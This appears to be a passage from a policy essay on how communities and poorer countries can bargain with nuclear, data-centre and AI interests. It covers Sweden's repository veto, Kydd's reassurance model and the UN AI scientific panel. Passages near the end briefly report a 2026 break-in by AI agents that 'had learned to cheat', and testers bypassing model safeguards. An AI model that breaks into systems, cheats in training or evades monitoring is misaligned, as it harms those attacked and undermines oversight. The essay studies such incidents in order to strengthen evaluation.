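Sweden gave local people a veto as well as money for advice. SKB, a company owned by the nuclear industry, needed somewhere to bury spent fuel that will stay dangerous for about 100,000 years. In the early 1990s it wrote to every Swedish municipality to ask for volunteers, as the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* describes. Two in the north let SKB study their land, then voted against going further. SKB then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

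The government needed Östhammar's consent to approve the site, though it can override a refusal if the project is vital to the country and no other suitable place will take it. Östhammar also had money to hire experts and review SKB's plans. The money came from a state-run fund that nuclear companies pay into, so SKB could not cut off funding to a reviewer it disliked.

In January 2018 the radiation regulator supported the application, but the environmental court wanted more evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. SKB supplied more. Östhammar's council approved the plan in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions (Dalton, *Sweden / Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov’t Go-Ahead*, 2020). Oskarshamn, the planned host of a related plant, had already agreed. In a local poll that year, 82% of respondents supported the repository (British government,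 *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*). The Swedish government issued the permits in January 2022 (ANS, *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant*, 2022).

This veto seems to have produced warranted trust, and academic assessments have been fairly favourable. But Östhammar was an unusual place to hold a veto, because the nuclear plant and SKB are two of its largest private employers, according to Östhammar municipality (2024). The two candidate municipalities had also agreed with the industry on investments worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor, with three quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. The money depended on approval, so both municipalities had a reason to say yes.

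Environmental groups thought Östhammar gave up its leverage too early. It voted to accept a repository for spent nuclear fuel before the government had formally asked. MKG, the groups' office for reviewing nuclear waste plans, called this unfortunate in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*.

| | Stillwater | Superfund grants | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
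| Residents' leverage | Lawsuits, then equal votes and arbitration | A right to comment | A veto |
| Who pays the adviser | The mine | Mostly the federal government | A fund that nuclear companies pay into |
| Who chooses the adviser | The local groups | The residents' group | The municipality |
| Main limit | Suing over a permit can end parts of the deal | No new samples or challenges to final decisions | The government can sometimes override a refusal |

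### What towns have won from data centres

AI companies need land, electricity and often water for their data centres, and local governments control some of these. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a data-centre complex linked to Amazon. Annexation would have given the complex city water. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with an air-cooled design.

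Project Blue's developer had a good outside option. If a data centre is worth 100 in one town and the company could make 80 by building it elsewhere, Nash's bargaining formula splits the difference of 20 equally, so the town gets only 10.

In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled within weeks. It let the project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use, and about $14 million for fire services, farmland and community projects. In January 2026, Microsoft promised more broadly to pay electricity rates that cover its data centres' costs, replenish more water than it uses and stop asking for local property-tax breaks.

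None of these terms concerns what the models inside the data centres are allowed to do. If a town somewhere has won a say over model safety, the deal isn't widely known.

One obstacle is that American planning law mainly governs how people use land, so a board that refused a permit because of a model's hacking scores would probably lose in court. The company that builds a data centre often doesn't train the models either, so Related Digital can promise to limit fan noise but not that OpenAI will run its monitors. An AI developer can also move a model to a data centre somewhere without such a condition.

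Residents also have little reason to ask for an inspector at OpenAI. They bear nearly all the noise but share the risk from AI with everyone else. If they gave up $1 million in funding for their fire service to get an inspector, they would pay the whole cost of something that mostly helped other people.

A private contract like Stillwater's could get around the limits of planning law, because the two sides can include any terms they agree on. A residents' group could drop its opposition in return for, say, prompt notice of any break-in by a model trained on the site. State governments are in a stronger position, since they can regulate both AI and land, and they serve more of the people at risk.

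### Do vetoes invite hold-up?

A party with a veto can wait until the other side has spent its money and then demand more, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a developer must spend 60 to prepare a project that will then be worth 100. If the town can still refuse after the money is spent, they split the 100 evenly. The developer gets 50, loses 10 overall, and would have done better not to start. If they negotiate before the developer spends anything, they split the net gain of 40 and each gets 20.

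The timing of a veto matters a lot. Training is the big expense in AI, so a public veto that applied only at release would come after the developer had spent the money. It would also not cover internal models like the one behind the July break-in. It would be better to agree on the conditions before training starts. Östhammar municipality similarly wants the conditions on a nuclear facility stated clearly before it decides whether to veto it.

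Limits on a veto can also reduce hold-up. Stillwater's groups can't use arbitration to force the company to spend unlimited sums, and Sweden's government can override an unreasonable town. But each limit weakens the public's position too. A developer facing a $1 million cap, for example, knows the most it can lose in arbitration.

Companies can also take advantage of communities, because a company has less reason to keep its side of the bargain once residents have dropped their lawsuit. Kenney and colleagues advise communities to schedule the company's concessions before their own and to make the agreement legally binding.

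### Does company money capture the advisers?

An adviser paid by a company may go easy on it, as may an AI evaluator paid by the developer it evaluates. *Renegotiating the Energy Transition* (Wiseman, Baka and Spangler, 2026) reports that residents and scholars are already suspicious of private deals between energy developers and the places that host them. To guard against such influence, the EPA refuses its grants to any group funded by a possible polluter, though the agency says it also has a scheme in which polluters pay for a community's adviser under a settlement.

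Kenney and colleagues reply that it is worse for a community to have no money to check on a company than to take the company's money. This is persuasive for Stillwater, where the company pays the advisers but the groups choose them. The company has less control over these advisers than AI developers have over evaluators they choose themselves.

Still, the company has some financial power. The $135,000 a year guaranteed in 2000 would be worth roughly $245,000 in 2024, less than half of that year's budget. Other clauses probably cover part of the rest, but some may depend on the company's agreement each year.

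The groups have obtained stricter rules on groundwater and, according to the Climate and Community Institute, still argue with the company over how much closing the mines will cost. This is better evidence against capture than the lack of any arbitration in 24 years, because a captured group wouldn't go to arbitration either.

Public money has its own problems. According to EPA's *Agency Management of The Superfund Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program*, the agency's auditors examined the Superfund grants after an allegation of embezzlement from one group and concerns about a conflict of interest at another. Sweden's fund is a real example of the pooled funding that could pay AI evaluators, but someone would still need to audit whoever spends the money.

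## Negotiations between countries with and without large-scale computing

Governments also negotiate over AI, most of them from a weak position. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These estimates come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The computing estimates omit secret clusters, but those would most likely be in the United States or China too.

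A Kenyan or Portuguese minister who thinks a model is unsafe has to persuade a foreign company, or one of the two governments that can give it orders. Most rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and 118 countries, most of them poorer, take no part in the main international discussions about governing it.

### What other countries can offer or withhold

Some places with little computing power control something AI companies depend on. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch government can block ASML's exports, which gives it far more influence than its own few data centres would.

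Minerals, energy and transport routes give other countries less bargaining power. In June, Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama were among ten new partners in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Chile has copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal. But most minerals have more than one supplier, so a country that refused to sell would usually make a data centre more expensive rather than prevent its construction.

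Countries get more bargaining power from their markets when they act together. Suppose fifty countries each provide 1% of a developer's revenue. If one of them bans a model that nobody has tested independently, the developer loses 1%, but if all fifty do, it loses half and will probably agree to the tests. But each country might prefer to get the model early while the other 49 keep the ban, so such a group tends to break up unless its members have bound themselves in advance, as EU members have.

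The UN panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages have the data and digital foundations that AI developers would need to include them. A government would find it awkward to withhold this data, because doing so would mainly hurt its own citizens, whose language the models would continue to handle badly.

Governments can also withhold their approval. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that 86 countries signed a statement on AI at a summit in New Delhi in February, and that the hosts delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures. Governments that collect signatures evidently value them. But this statement contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI, so the countries that signed it got little in return.

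The rivalry between the United States and China may be other countries' best source of bargaining power. A government that can switch to a Chinese model has a better alternative if negotiations with an American supplier fail, and vice versa.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

A country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model has to consider whether the supplier's government will cut it off. This worry became more concrete in 2026, when the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Brookings reports that many Pax Silica members then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

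In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how one state can reassure another. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation, an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it, and neither side knows which kind the other is. A state can show that it is trustworthy by making a concession large enough that an untrustworthy state wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would.

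Here is a simplified, one-sided example with invented numbers. South, a country with few chips, is considering a long deal to supply minerals to North and run its public services on North's models. South gains 20 if North is trustworthy, but loses 60 if North later demands favours by threatening to switch the models off. South should sign only if it thinks North is at least 75% likely to be trustworthy, because 0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60. It currently thinks the chance is 50%, so it refuses.

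A trustworthy North would gain 50 from a lasting partnership, while an untrustworthy one would gain 30 by exploiting South until South left. Before South decides, North can offer to pay for a data centre that South will own.

| Cost of the data centre to North | Trustworthy North's net gain if South signs | Untrustworthy North's net gain if South signs | What the offer would show |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
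| 20 | 30 | 10 | Nothing, since both kinds would make it |
| 40 | 10 | −10 | North is trustworthy |
| 60 | −10 | −30 | Nothing, since neither kind would make it |

Only a concession that costs between 30 and 50 reassures South.

If squeezing South were worth 70 instead of 30, no gift of this kind would work, because an untrustworthy North would always be willing to give more than a trustworthy one. North would need a concession that hurts an untrustworthy state more than a trustworthy one. For instance, it could put a copy of the model on South's servers, where North can't switch it off. North would then lose the power to threaten a shutoff, which a trustworthy state never meant to use but which was an untrustworthy state's only reason for the deal.

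Kydd's full model has two rounds, and each side doubts the other. South might have to show that it won't pass North's chips to a rival, perhaps by letting inspectors count them. Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and in 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. Kydd argues that sacrifices like these convinced Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

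By this standard, the United States has done little to reassure its partners. A fund linked to Pax Silica expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama. The United States could easily afford these awards even if it planned to cut off its partners' access to models, so they are weak evidence that it will maintain that access.

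China has a stronger claim, because Chinese companies have released many models with downloadable weights. A country that has downloaded one keeps it whatever the Chinese government decides later. But the companies also release models to win customers, so the releases are weak evidence of the government's intentions. Participants in a July dialogue at Brookings thought commercial pressure was making these companies less open. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so this kind of reassurance also reduces safety.

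### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies in rich countries made most of these chemicals and knew the most about substitutes. China and India stayed out at first. Their growing use of the chemicals could have undone everyone else's cuts, and they didn't want to pay for expensive replacements. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

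Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's board. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all 14 vote, at least ten must be in favor, including at least four from each group. Donors therefore can't impose conditions on recipients, and recipients can't spend the donors' money, without majority support from the other group.

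Technical panels advise the treaty's members on which substitutes work and what they cost. Many of the experts come from the industries concerned, so they know what a factory can do but may favour whatever their employers sell. Another weakness is that the fund depends on rich countries agreeing every three years to refill it.

A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for AI testing laboratories, computing time and trained staff in poorer countries. Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay China and India under the Protocol, because both could damage the ozone layer for everyone, but a country without chips has no dangerous training run to give up. The closest thing it can offer is a promise not to host data centres for companies avoiding another country's rules.

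### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the published research, and governments then approve the summary of each report line by line, by consensus. The scientists can reject a change that contradicts the full report. The IPCC has no fund and can't tell anyone to cut emissions.

A government that has approved a sentence about rising seas can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. A poor island nation also has the same right to object as a superpower.

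Getting governments to agree on a scientific report can mean losing content, and it takes time. In 2014 governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary of an IPCC report, though the figures stayed in the full report. The last complete set of IPCC reports took about eight years, and AI can change a lot in that time. In July 2018, eight years before the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report, OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-2.

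### Two scientific reports on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. In a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, compared it to an IPCC report and said more than 30 countries and international organisations back it. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel, and the writers can record disagreements in the text, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Governments don't approve the report line by line. The rules for the first report gave its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the final say on scope, writers and wording.

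The UN's scientific panel has 40 members from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in an open call, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In February, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years, with the United States voting against. They serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The UN doesn't review or approve their findings, and military uses of AI are outside their remit.

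| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair | No right to it |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | The 40 members | No right to it |
| Government AI institutes | Each government | Each government | By agreement with each company |

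Without line-by-line approval, both groups can work quickly. The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months and published it on 1 July. But a government that dislikes the findings can say that it never agreed to them. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This protects the panel from accusations of alarmism, but it could keep out an early warning that only a few members recognize.

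Some people doubt the panel's independence. One Chinese member, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Joëlle Barral of France has led research at Google DeepMind. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the UN's plans for spreading AI rely on investment from the same companies whose power worries the panel. In the panel's favour, its listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and a charitable fund, and include no AI developer and neither of the two leading countries.

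Excluding everybody with industry ties would also remove people who know how developers work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and creating a separate council where companies could give advice. This seems sensible, as long as the council's advice is public.

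### Government AI institutes

A government that wants to examine a model before its release needs its own testers. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI safety institutes. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

Membership doesn't give a government access to anything. The American institute has agreements with five developers to test their models before release. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were announced in May 2026. In June President Trump signed an order under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Brookings notes that the order doesn't mention testing and gives the institute's parent agency only an advisory role.

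Britain's institute has also produced evidence that outsiders can use. Clare said the institute's testers needed only minutes at the start of 2025 to find a way around all of a new model's safeguards, but seven to ten hours for the latest models. A Kenyan official who could not have run the test can use the result, but has to trust both the company that supplied the model and a foreign government, which may want its own AI industry to do well.

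### The Geneva meeting and the two blocs

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created along with the panel, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The result was an 18-page summary by the two chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September.

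UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs saw governments moving closer together: AI brings both benefits and risks, countries need help to close the gaps between them, AI must respect human rights and protect children, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these points, and the chairs' summary is not binding.

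Governments disagreed more in their own statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to follow international human rights law, while a joint statement by China and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, didn't mention human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies access to AI technology as the shared theme most likely to lead to real commitments.

In written submissions before the meeting, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments may care just as much about safety, since a country that can't test a model can't do much with a safety rule. This difference in priorities could even be the basis for a deal like Montreal's, in which poorer countries support common safety rules and get money and expertise in return. But the UN hadn't set up its proposed AI fund by July, and the president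 of the General Assembly said it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

The United States doesn't want such a deal. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, head of its delegation to the New Delhi summit. The United States still signed the summit's non-binding statement and has built Pax Silica up to 24 members.

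China presents itself as a partner to poorer countries. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, says that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that developing countries lacked the capacity to evaluate and audit AI and that China was helping them build it. Later that month, 29 countries, none of them Western and few of them African, signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings dialogue saw it as more of a show than a set of clear commitments.

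Smaller countries can sometimes host talks that the two leading countries can't. In May, for example, Singapore hosted scientists for a second round of talks on which safety research should come first (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). But agreeing on a list of research questions doesn't commit anyone to working on them.

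The next Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The General Assembly hasn't yet authorised any later meetings.

### Can a shared panel make up for one-sided evidence?

The argument for a shared scientific panel runs roughly as follows:

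1. Poorer countries can't assess advanced models themselves.
2. They have reason to doubt assessments by American or Chinese companies and governments.
3. A panel with members from 37 countries is unlikely to favour any one of them.
4. So poorer countries have better reason to trust the panel's assessment.

The argument works if the main danger is a biased reading of the evidence. An American and a Chinese expert have different loyalties, so their agreement is some evidence that loyalty didn't bias their reading. But the argument works much less well if the evidence itself is incomplete. If there is a one in five chance that the companies' test results are misleading, forty perfect experts who rely on those results will still be misled one time in five. Goldman's point about rumours that all come from one source applies here.

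The panel warns in its July report that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". For that warning it cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, so agreement between the two reports counts for less than agreement between two independent ones.

Ozone scientists had an advantage over AI researchers because anyone can sample the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Neither finding required a company to open its records. An unreleased AI model leaves no similar trace that a country such as Kenya could measure.

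Some evidence about AI exists outside the companies, and poorer countries have part of it. The panel's report describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that told patients they had been given intravenous insecticides when the translations should have said antibiotics. A Tigrinya-speaking nurse can check such translations without the companies' help. A shared panel can build warranted trust on questions like this, and on the behaviour of any model that its members can download.

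The Hugging Face break-in falls somewhere in between. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short study on the incident, described in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The study concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI wasn't the only source of evidence. But only OpenAI had the training records showing how its agents had learned to cheat, and the panel has no right to demand such records because its mandate is to assess existing research.

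Governments could narrow this gap without giving 193 countries access to a model. The panel could nominate a few evaluators from countries with little computing power to join the teams already working inside developers, or it could submit secret questions to a sealed test like the one Google ran in August. Companies would have to agree, and the panel can't force them to. But a country about to host a large data centre could ask for either arrangement as one of its conditions.
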